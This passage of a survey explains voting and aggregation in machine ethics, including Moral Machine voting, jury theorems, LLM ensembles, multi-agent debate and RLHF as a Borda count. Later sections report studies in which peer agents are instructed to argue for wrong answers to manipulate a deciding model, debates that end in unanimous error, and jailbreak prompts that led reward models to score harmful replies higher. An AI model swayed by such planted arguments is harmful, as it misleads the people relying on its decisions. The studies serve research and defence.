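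But the distance counts how many pairs are reversed, which is little guide to how serious each reversal is. Suppose the ethical CP-net matches the planner's, and another car differs from it only in preferring to drive fast on country roads. Its distance is one-sixth, so with a threshold of 0.2 the car may follow its own preferences. If the motorway is closed, it will speed down the country road, which a hard constraint would have prevented.

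Another approach is to learn the limits from examples. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, built an agent that learns constraints by observing a teacher, then uses them to guide its search for rewards. A parent could show a film recommender which films are suitable for a child, and it would then avoid films similar to the unsuitable ones, even if the child would have enjoyed them. In the experiments, the agent stayed within the constraints without losing much reward. According to Rossi and Mattei, the designer can adjust the constraints' weight relative to rewards, which makes them soft rather than hard.

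These systems compare one agent's preferences or rewards with one set of limits, so they do not perform the fusion that Greene's group proposed. In 2018, Rossi and Mattei acknowledged that turning this proposal into concrete mechanisms for teams of people and machines was still an open challenge.

### Voting on the dilemmas themselves

A group that cannot agree on ethical principles could vote on moral questions directly. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that does this for a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must hit one of two groups of people. The data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors pairs of such outcomes and asks which one the car should choose, and included 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

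The system describes each outcome by 23 numbers. They cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are in total, and how many belong to each of 20 types, from pregnant women to dogs. For each person, the system learns a list β of 23 weights. It assumes that the person chooses outcome x over outcome z with probability

Φ(β·(x − z)),

where β·(x − z) is the weighted difference between the outcomes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difference is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either outcome. The larger the difference, the more predictable the choice. The system picks the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

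A car in an emergency has no time to evaluate 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged the models' weights into a single list beforehand. The car then computes a score for each available outcome and picks the highest. They proved that, if this average model represents the group's preferences, every rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic puts the same outcome among its winners. Plurality, Borda and Copeland, which choose different winners in the 55-agent profile, therefore share a winner here. The order of filtering and voting also no longer matters, because removing some outcomes doesn't change the scores of the others.

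The theorem makes the choice of voting rule look less important than it is, because most of the aggregation has already happened in the averaging. Suppose two people favour x over z with a weighted difference of 1, and a third favours z with a difference of 3. The average favours z. Under the model, however, each of the first two would choose x 84 percent of the time and the third almost never would, so x would get about 56 percent of the votes. The third person prevails in the average because predictable answers produce large weights. Averaging therefore treats predictability as strength of preference, which is again the problem of interpersonal comparison.

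Such conflicts were uncommon on the Moral Machine data. When the researchers compared the average model's choice with the Borda winner on rankings sampled from the individual models, the two agreed in 98.2 percent of tests with two outcomes and 95.1 percent of tests with ten.

These figures measure only what the averaging loses, not how well the individual models match what people think. The researchers couldn't test that match on the real data because they didn't know how people would have judged other dilemmas. In a simulation with ten features instead of 23, models learned from 30 answers per person led to the right winner 84.3 percent of the time. With 100 answers per person, this rose to 92.4 percent. With only 14 answers per person to set 23 weights, the models of real people are probably rough, though averaging over so many people may cancel some of the errors.

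In this design, the car uses the vote only when it has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and no legal constraint settles what to do. Noothigattu and colleagues want to add ethical principles over time and use the vote when the principles give no answer. The vote would then fill one of the gaps that worried Aristotle. They also describe a related kidney exchange system by Freedman and colleagues. It learned from 289 people how to prioritise patients, but used their judgments only to break ties between plans that matched as many patients with donors as possible.

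### Whose views, and who decides?

In 2020 Seth Baum criticised the idea that machines should take their ethics from a society's combined views. Someone first has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Each of these is an ethical decision, so a designer can't avoid making ethical decisions by relying on a vote.

The Moral Machine system illustrates all three. Its voters were the people who visited the website, which left out many of the pedestrians a self-driving car might hit. Its measurements depend on which features the designers recorded. These included gender, fitness and some occupations, so the system can learn to value a doctor's life differently from another person's, whether or not an ethical system should. And it combines the voters' views by averaging weights, which can produce a choice that most of them oppose.

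Baum and Slavkovik (Kevin Baum, not Seth) defend the objection in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that aggregating people's judgments can't replace moral reasoning about which considerations matter and how much. In their view, aggregation only moves that reasoning, often to somewhere harder to see, such as inside a learned model. They present this as a disagreement with a 2024 paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who want social choice theory to guide the alignment of AI systems.

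Noothigattu and colleagues had already replied that philosophers have debated the true principles for centuries without settling them, and machines have to act in the meantime, so an approximation that society accepts may be the best available. Another reply is that every alternative involves the same decisions. For example, an engineer who writes the hard constraints alone has decided that only one person's views count. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who claims that voting is neutral, but it doesn't show that voting is worse than the alternatives. Social choice theory also helps with the third decision, how to combine views, because it makes explicit what each method commits a group to, though it helps much less with deciding who gets a ballot.

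Baum and Slavkovik favour a machine that decides in separate steps, first evaluating the morally relevant features of each option, then classifying the options as permissible or not, and only then choosing among the permissible ones, where ordinary preferences may play a part. Their example is a system that must decide whether to remove a post containing a famous war photograph of a naked child. Suppose removing it scores 3 moral points and leaving it up scores 4. Both options are permissible if any positive score is enough, but if only the best score is enough, the system must leave the post up. The threshold therefore determines how much influence preferences can have. It may also rule out every option, in which case the machine needs a further rule, such as picking the least objectionable option or asking a person.

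### Letting the group draw the line

So far, someone outside the vote has declared A impermissible. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026) studies how a group could decide for itself which options are acceptable. Each agent reports a utility for every option and a threshold above which it approves. A rule then returns the options that have the group's consent, which may be all or none of them, and a later procedure picks one. The paper considers three reasons for withholding consent: too few agents approve, the option imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

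Suppose the 55 agents each approve their top three options. E then has 55 approvals, D 45, B 26, C 21 and A 18. If the group requires approval from at least half the agents, only D and E pass. The researchers prove that approval thresholds like this one are the only rules that judge each option separately and meet three mild conditions, including anonymity.

A threshold can't distinguish scattered mild objections from a united group that finds an option terrible. To protect minorities, the researchers adapt Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core. Under their version, a group S of agents who all disapprove of an option c can block it if

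(share of all options that every member of S prefers to c) > 1 − |S|/n.

The larger a group is, the fewer options its members must all prefer to a given option in order to block it. In the example, 37 agents disapprove of A and rank it last, below four-fifths of the options, so any 12 of them can block it. A's 18 supporters can block B in the same way, although B won under plurality when the group voted first and struck A afterwards. C is harder to block, since it takes all 34 agents who disapprove of it. They all prefer D and E to C, and those two options make up two-fifths of the total, just above the 21/55 required for a group of that size. Again, only D and E remain.

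The third reason excludes D. When every agent approves of some option, it is hard to justify consenting to one that some agents reject. The researchers use a form of pairwise majority voting that takes approvals into account, which leaves only E in this case.

On its own, the veto rule can let through options that hardly anyone approves of if the objectors don't agree on enough better ones. A modified version, the approval-weighted veto core, replaces |S|/n in the formula with the size of S divided by the number of agents who approve of the option. Whenever more agents disapprove of an option than approve of it, those who disapprove can block it. Small groups gain little extra power from this change. In a group of 100, ten agents can force out about 11 percent of the options, up from 10 percent, while forty can force out 67 percent, up from 40.

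The researchers tested the rules on five datasets, including political surveys, judgments about AI answers to ethical questions, and preferences about kidney allocation. In 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers, the majority threshold accepted an option that a minority could have blocked under the original veto rule. The veto rule accepted an option without majority approval in 52 of the 319 cases and in all nine political surveys. The approval-weighted version avoided both failures in every dataset. But it often accepted options that some agents rejected when other options had unanimous approval, so the pairwise comparison is also needed to meet all three requirements.

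These results show that the flaws occur in realistic data, but not that the accepted options are ethical. In the kidney and Moral Machine data, the researchers had to derive approvals from people's weights because nobody had asked them what they would consent to. The rules also protect only agents who take part. If all 55 agents approved of an option that endangered a bystander, the option would pass every test, and the group would need an outside principle to exclude it.

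The veto also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a near-copy of A, which every agent ranks next to A. D and E now make up only a third of the options, which is too little for the 34 agents to block C. The 18 supporters of A prefer four of the six options to C, just short of the 37/55 they need to block it. So C has the group's consent under the original veto rule, although nobody has changed their mind about it. The approval-weighted version still excludes C, because most agents disapprove of it.

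Dong and colleagues assume that agents report honestly and leave strategic behaviour to future work, but false reports can change the outcome in the 55-agent example. With honest reports, the approval-weighted veto followed by the pairwise comparison leaves only E, which A's 18 supporters rank third. If ten of them falsely rank E last and disapprove of it, they can block it. D, their second choice, is then the only option with the group's consent and is chosen.

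## When one answer is correct, does voting find it?

Ana likes the coast road and Ben likes the pass, and neither is mistaken. But if the three travellers disagree about whether snow has closed the pass, one answer is correct whatever anyone wants, and each ballot is evidence about it. What matters then is how often a rule finds the right answer, and the rule doesn't have to be fair. If only the planner has a weather report, a dictatorship by the planner may be the best rule available.

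### The jury theorem

The basic result, now known as the jury theorem, comes from Condorcet's 1785 essay. The theorem concerns an odd number of agents answering a yes/no question. Each is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If p is above one-half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

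Three agents who are each right 70 percent of the time can win the vote for the right answer either unanimously or by two to one. The chance of this is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Five such agents reach 0.837 and eleven reach 0.922.

Two extra agents change the result only if a single vote decided it and both of them back the losing side. If the right answer was one vote behind, they rescue it with probability p². If it was one vote ahead, they defeat it with probability (1 − p)². Combining the two cases, going from n = 2k + 1 agents to n + 2 changes the accuracy by

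C(n, k) × [p(1 − p)]^(k+1) × (2p − 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of n. From three agents to five, with p = 0.7, the gain is 3 × 0.21² × 0.4 = 0.053. If p is below one-half, the last factor is negative and a larger group does worse. Five agents who are each right 40 percent of the time get the right answer only 32 percent of the time.

With more than two options, plurality voting can improve accuracy even when each agent is usually wrong, as long as each picks the right answer more often than any other. For example, if three agents each choose the right one of four options 40 percent of the time and each wrong one 20 percent of the time, plurality with random tie-breaking is right 44.8 percent of the time. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a general version for K options. Its lower bound on the group's accuracy approaches 1 as the group grows,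 but applies only to groups of more than K/Δ² agents, where Δ is the right answer's lead over the next most likely one. With four options and a lead of 10 percentage points, that means more than 400 agents. The paper gives a separate result for small groups.

### When agents make the same mistakes

All of this depends on independent errors. If three agents rely on the same faulty weather report, they are right or wrong together, and the group's accuracy stays at 0.7 however many such agents join. Partial overlap also limits the gain. If the agents all copy one source on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, three agents reach an accuracy of 0.742 instead of 0.784, and adding more agents cannot raise accuracy above 0.85.

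Overlapping errors can make a group less accurate than each of its members. Suppose three agents answer ten questions. All three are right on five of them, two are right on one, and only one is right on the other four. Each agent can then be right on seven questions, but the majority is right on only six.

### Giving better agents more weight

Agents also differ in accuracy. Suppose one agent is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent, all independently. A simple majority is right with probability

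0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.792.

The group would do better to ignore the vote and follow its best member.

Bayes' rule gives the best weights. Assume that yes and no are equally likely before anyone answers. If an agent with accuracy p says yes, the odds in favour of yes are multiplied by p/(1 − p). If it says no, they are divided by the same number. Because the errors are independent, we can multiply the factors for all the agents, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The most probable answer is therefore the winner of a weighted vote in which each agent's weight is

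log(p/(1 − p)).

The expert's weight is log 9 ≈ 2.20, and the other two each have a weight of log 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Together they can't outvote the expert, so the weighted vote is right 90 percent of the time. It would take six such agents in agreement to overrule the expert. If the other two were right 80 percent of the time instead, their combined weight would be 2.77, enough to overrule the expert, and the group's accuracy would be 92.8 percent. An agent that guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

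*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to K options. If an agent's wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, its weight is log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). The paper proves that no other way of combining the answers is right more often, and that the weighted vote beats each individual agent unless one agent's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. If all agents are equally accurate, the weights are equal and a plurality vote is optimal.

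### Voting rules as estimates

Condorcet's idea also applies to rankings. Suppose the options have a true order, and each agent gets each pair of them right with probability p, independently, where p is above one-half. (An agent whose judgments form a cycle starts again.) If a proposed true order agrees with the ballots on a pairs and disagrees on d, the probability of those ballots is proportional to

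pᵃ(1 − p)ᵈ.

The order that makes the ballots most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate, is therefore the one with the most agreements. Peyton Young pointed out in 1988 that this is the Kemeny ranking. In the 19-agent cycle, the Kemeny ranking has six more agreements than the next best order. If p is 0.6, the ballots are 1.5⁶, or about 11, times as probable under the Kemeny ranking as under that order.

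The option most likely to be best may not top the most likely ranking. Its probability of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. Young showed that when p is barely above one-half, the Borda winner has the highest such sum. Each ranking's probability then rises almost in proportion to the number of pairwise votes it agrees with. When we add up the probabilities of the rankings that put D first, agreements about the other options balance out, because those options appear in every possible order. That leaves the pairwise votes that favor D, and their number is D's Borda score.

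This partly resolves the dispute over the 55-agent profile, if the agents are estimating a fact. The most likely ranking puts E first, whatever the value of p. But if all orders are equally likely beforehand and the agents get fewer than about 52 percent of pairs right, D is more likely than E to be the best option. Above that level, E is more likely to be best. So the choice between Borda and Condorcet here depends on how reliable the agents are, at least in this simple model. The model isn't very realistic, since it assumes agents are as likely to confuse the best option with the worst as with a close rival.

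In 2005 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm asked which voting rules give the maximum-likelihood estimate of the best option under at least one model with independent ballots. Every scoring rule does, under a model in which the probability of a ballot doubles with each point it gives to the truly best option. The probability of all the ballots together is then proportional to 2 to the power of that option's total score, so the option with the highest score is the most likely to be best.

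Instant-runoff and the Condorcet rules fail the test because they are not consistent in Young's sense. If two sets of ballots each make the same option the most likely to be best, the combined set must too, because the probabilities multiply. A rule that always picks the option most likely to be best is therefore consistent. This makes inconsistency a more serious fault when the goal is to find the best option than when the agents are only stating what they want.

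### Groups of language models

Developers often put the same question to several language models, or to one model several times, and combine the answers. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 such systems. Most let one designated agent decide or used plurality voting, and only one added up utilities.

They then compared ten methods on multiple-choice tests. In each trial, ten agents built on the same model ranked the possible answers independently. The baseline was the ballot of one agent picked at random. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, voting helped some models much more than others:

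| Model | One agent | Plurality | Borda | Ranked pairs | One agent that sees all ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8% | 65.9% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 64.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.1% | 64.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen-1.5 110B | 72.8% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

The ranking rules hardly differ, which fits the theory, since equally accurate agents gain nothing from more complicated ways of finding the top answer. The choice of rule mattered more on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, where the small model Llama 3 8B was right 22.2 percent of the time under plurality and 24.5 percent under Borda.

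Voting usually helped with as few as three agents. When Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the ten GPT agents with agents that voted at random, most voting rules performed well until four had been replaced. Letting a single agent decide after seeing the others' ballots was less robust. When those ballots were random, GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU fell to 36.9 percent, far below its accuracy when answering alone.

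### Different models, same errors

Different language models make many of the same mistakes, which limits how independent their errors are when several of them vote. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked among the nine wrong answers at random, the most popular one would have been chosen by about 23 percent of the models. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

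Choosing better models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Related models share many wrong answers, but so do some with no known connection. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

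*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of its legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. But when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's poor performance to these shared errors. Equal weights may also have contributed, because a simple majority can be less accurate than its best member even when errors are independent, as in the group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

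### Finding the weights without an answer key

Calculating the optimal weights requires each model's accuracy, which we can measure only on questions whose answers we already know. Ai and colleagues therefore propose both Optimal Weight, the weighted vote described above, and Inverse Surprising Popularity, which needs no answer key and uses only a record of how often the models agree.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 are always right, while agents 3 and 4 guess on every yes/no question. On a new question, the first two say yes and the other two say no, so a majority vote is tied. In past answers, agents 1 and 2 always agree, while every other pair agrees half of the time. For each agent, the algorithm estimates how likely each answer would have been if one other agent had answered the opposite way, then averages these estimates over all the other agents. Agent 1 would certainly have said no if agent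 2 had, but would have been equally likely to say yes or no if agent 3 had answered differently.

Adding up these estimates gives an expected 5/3 votes for yes and 7/3 for no. Each answer got two votes, which is a third of a vote more than expected for yes and a third less for no, so the algorithm picks yes. With these four agents it is always right, whereas a majority vote with random tie-breaking is right seven times in eight. The name comes from an older method, designed for human crowds, that compares each answer's votes with a forecast based on the others' actual answers. Here, that method picks no. The researchers prove that, when errors are independent, their algorithm gives the right answer a larger expected lead than majority voting does.

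The two algorithms can also work together. The group can treat the second one's answers as a provisional answer key, use them to estimate each model's accuracy, and then apply the optimal weights. Another variant looks for the accuracies that best explain how often the models agree. The researchers tested both on GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, and they scored the same to two decimal places:

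| Task | Majority | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Estimated optimal weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two AI answers people prefer (UltraFeedback) | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| Which mothers will leave a health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The gains over a majority vote are small but statistically clear. In each of the 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models on the three tasks, at least one of the new methods beat majority voting. But on MMLU, the weighted vote was less accurate than the best single model, and adding four weaker models lowered the vote's accuracy from 90.4 percent to about 88.6. Ideal weights would prevent this, because the group could give an unhelpful model a weight of zero.

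The likely weakness is that both methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. If agents 3 and 4 in the example copied each other's guesses, they would also always agree, and you couldn't tell from the record which pair was reliable. The methods still helped when models shared an error. On 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong answer, a majority vote was right 17.2 percent of the time and the weighted vote 24.8 percent.

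### Stopping the count early

Asking many models is expensive, and often the last few answers can't affect the result. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) stops asking as soon as the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more votes than there are models left to ask. With nine models, five identical answers are enough to stop.

Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, answered five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. A vote of all nine was right 87.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 84.8 percent for the best single model. Voting among different models can therefore improve accuracy even though they share some errors. Early stopping kept the average at 87.0 percent while reducing the average number of models asked from 9 to 5.84 and the amount of text processed by 44 percent.

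The stopping rule accounts for most of the reduction in the number of models, since asking them in random order still required only 6.32 on average. The full method first asks the models that have most often agreed with the group on similar questions, which mainly reduces the amount of text. On the easiest set, school mathematics, 90 percent of questions needed only five models, compared with a third on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

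Logically, the stopping rule can never change the winner. Yet Liu and colleagues list seven of the 198 GPQA questions on which early stopping gave a wrong answer and a full vote would have been right. This can't happen if both methods use the same set of answers. Their main results show identical GPQA accuracy for both methods, so the error list may come from a separate run.

### Does discussion help?

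Instead of voting straight away, the models can read one another's answers and revise their own. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven ways of ending such a discussion. Three required a certain level of agreement: more than half, more than two-thirds, or everyone. The other four were votes, in which agents named one answer, ranked the answers, approved any number of them, or divided 25 points among them. Each group had three agents, all built on Llama 3 8B but with different expert roles. The table shows the average score for each type, leaving out approval voting:

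| Task | One agent, reasoning step by step | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 54.0 | 51.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 36.0 | 31.1 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 28.4 | 54.8 |

Approval voting failed to produce a decision 59 percent of the time, because the agents tended to approve every answer.

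The researchers conclude that consensus suits questions of knowledge and voting suits reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Scores often varied by two or three points between runs, which is as large as the gaps on MMLU and GPQA. Voting's average advantage of 13.2 points on the reasoning tasks comes almost entirely from two of the three tasks. The murder mysteries in MuSR normally have two suspects, so a guess would be right half the time, and scores below 30 percent suggest that many answers were unusable for some other reason. The discussions also differed in length, because agents could vote only after three rounds, while consensus groups finished after 1.42 rounds on average. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg's earlier master's thesis (2024), also tested a single judge, which did well on the same kinds of tasks as voting.

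In a further test on StrategyQA, adding agents raised accuracy slightly and adding rounds of discussion lowered it slightly. Choi and colleagues looked at this question directly. They asked five copies of a model to answer independently and took a vote, then let the copies debate and voted again. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
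| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| The same form, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |

Debate lowered accuracy most in arithmetic, where the Qwen agents scored 99 percent by voting immediately and 67 percent after three rounds in which every agent saw all the answers. Debate sometimes beat voting, as when the agents took on roles such as doctor and psychologist and two rounds of debate raised accuracy on medical questions from 82.4 to 84.2 percent. With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, debate at best matched voting on the two benchmarks tested.

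Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model of how agents update. Picture an agent's belief as an urn with 10 balls, of which 7 stand for the right answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball, and each time it hears a peer's answer it adds a ball for that answer. If the peer is equally reliable, the expected share of right balls after one answer is

0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7,

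the same as before. Some debates lead an agent towards the truth and others lead it away, but the average stays put. A process with this property is called a martingale. In the experiments, the agents' average individual accuracy was indeed roughly flat from round to round.

The urn model leaves out the main reason for debating, which is that a good argument might persuade more than a bad one. If agents changed their minds more readily when the other side was right, their average accuracy would rise. The researchers simulated an extreme form of this by preventing agents from abandoning a right answer once they had found it, and the Qwen agents scored 82.9 percent after five rounds. This can't be done in practice, because nobody knows in advance which answers are right. When agents leaned towards the majority's answer instead, debate improved but still fell short of the 76.9 percent from a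 vote without debate. For these small models, at least, the arguments seem to have persuaded agents of wrong answers about as often as right ones.

Deliberately bad arguments can do much more harm. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make the final decision after reading five peers' answers and reasons. They told zero to five of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The tasks were MMLU-Pro questions, tests for social bias, and choices about which software tool to use. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

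Most models withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. Gemma's accuracy fell below 10 percent when all five peers were misleading. Accuracy fell further when the misleading peers were more capable or made longer arguments. A model trained to reason before answering was similarly vulnerable.

These results show that a deciding agent adds little protection, because it gives up correct answers it could have found alone. They don't show that it does worse than a vote, since a vote among the five peers would also have failed once three of them backed the same wrong answer.

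### When to leave the question open

If models can talk one another into an error, unanimity is a poor sign that it is safe to act. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions in four rounds. They disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and 23.9 percent of these debates ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. Including the questions on which they agreed from the start, 586 of the 4,158 (14.1 percent) ended in unanimous error.

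The researchers propose a way for the group to abstain. Each model gives a probability for every possible answer, and the system averages the models' probabilities for each answer. Using a separate set of questions with known answers, it finds a threshold that the right answer's average probability exceeds at least 95 percent of the time. For a new question, it keeps every answer above the threshold. If only one is left, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it refers the question to a person. If the new questions resemble the old ones, the right answer is among those kept at least 95 percent of the time on average. This guarantee covers all questions, including those referred to a person, so the system may be right less than 95 percent of the time when it acts.

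After the last round, this procedure kept more than one answer in 81.9 percent of the cases where the models unanimously chose a wrong answer. It also did so in 31.9 percent of the cases where they unanimously chose the right one, which caused much unnecessary review. The results varied greatly by subject. In law, the models often gave the right answer almost no probability, so the threshold had to be 0.3 percent to retain enough of the right answers. The procedure caught 97.5 percent of the unanimous errors in law, but it kept an average of 6.9 of the ten options and resolved only 6.2 percent of the questions by itself. In mathematics, it resolved nearly all the questions but caught only 11.4 percent of the unanimous errors.

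A much simpler rule does about as well. If the system acts only when the top answer's average probability is at least 95 percent, it catches 79.4 percent of the unanimous errors and holds back 26.8 percent of the correct unanimous answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and see their method's advantages as the guarantee and the list of remaining candidates it gives the human reviewer.

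## How are people's preferences combined to steer an AI system?

Chatbot developers also combine many people's judgments, often on questions with no correct answer. One user wants a blunt reply to a medical question and another wants a cautious one, but both normally use the same model. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's comparisons of responses into one score for each response.

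### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF has three steps:

1. Annotators see a prompt with two possible responses and pick the one they prefer. The developers collect many such comparisons from many people.
2. The developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each response x a number r(x). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which an annotator picks x over y with probability 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))). They then look for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.
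3. They train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour.

If two responses have equal rewards, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that people will choose it 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent of the time.

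The formula gives each response a single reward, whoever is judging. Suppose 60 percent of the choices favour x over y. The fitted rewards are the same whether every annotator leans slightly towards x, or 60 percent of annotators always choose x and the rest always choose y. In the second case, the formula treats a real disagreement as noise. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this kind of estimation suits people who are all trying to judge the same fact, but not people whose values differ.

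Reward learning combines many people's preferences into one ranking of responses, so it is a ranking rule even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

### Why the rule is the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved which rule it is. They assume a finite set of responses, unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any number. The fitted rewards then rank the responses by Borda count. (They also add a small penalty for large rewards, because a unanimous preference could otherwise push the rewards apart for ever. The penalty doesn't affect the order.)

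The reason is short. At the best fit, no small change to r(x) makes the choices more probable. Without the penalty, this requires that, for every response x,

sum over y of 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))) = sum over y of the share of people who prefer x to y.

The right-hand side is x's Borda score divided by the number of people. The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher rewards, so ranking responses by reward must give the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

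If the options in the 55-agent profile were five responses, the fit would look like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 72 | 101 | 107 | 136 | 134 |
| Fitted reward | −0.58 | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Training would favour D. The fitted model predicts that 50.8 percent of the agents prefer D to E, although 28 of the 55 prefer E to D.

The weaknesses of the Borda count also apply here. Leaving C out of the comparisons would put E ahead of D, and an annotator who wants E to win can mark D as worse in every comparison that includes it.

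Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80 percent of users prefer a response that leaves it out. More data wouldn't help, because no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always rank responses by average utility. The ranking fitted to the comparisons does match average utility in the special case where people's deviations from the average follow the same random pattern for every response.

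The researchers also tested reward models built on language models. Annotators had picked either the more helpful or the less harmful of two responses, but the data did not record which question they had answered. The researchers then used "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1 percent of these prompts. A modified model, which learns a range of possible scores for each response and uses the low end, reduced this to 13.4 percent. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. These figures are for the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them.

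### When a reward model overrules everyone

The Borda result assumes the reward model can assign any score to any response. A real reward model must also score responses nobody has compared, so it computes each reward from features of the response. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of fixed features. They assume each annotator's preferences also come from such a sum.

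They prove that the Bradley–Terry fit can then violate Pareto efficiency, giving y a higher reward than x although every annotator prefers x. The Borda count never does this, so the fault comes from the restriction to linear rewards. The fit can also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rewards to follow the majority ranking whenever there is one and a linear reward can produce it. Both results hold for a broad class of other fitting methods. (One value in the published proof is wrong, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that it can be corrected.)

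Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the Pareto failure with an example that needs only one annotator. Suppose this annotator values a response at 0.5 times its first feature plus 1 times its second:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Annotator's value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 |
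| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

If the squares of the two learned weights must add up to 1, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature. That separates a from the other two responses as far as possible, and the tiny difference between b and c hardly affects the fit. The learned reward therefore ranks b above c, although the only annotator prefers c. With several annotators, a similar error can occur without an explicit limit on the weights, because large weights fit badly wherever the annotators disagree.

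Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. A response could then get a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. They show that this can happen even with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded weights. The proofs use constructed cases, so they don't show how often trained reward models make this mistake.

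Each of the three papers proposes a remedy:

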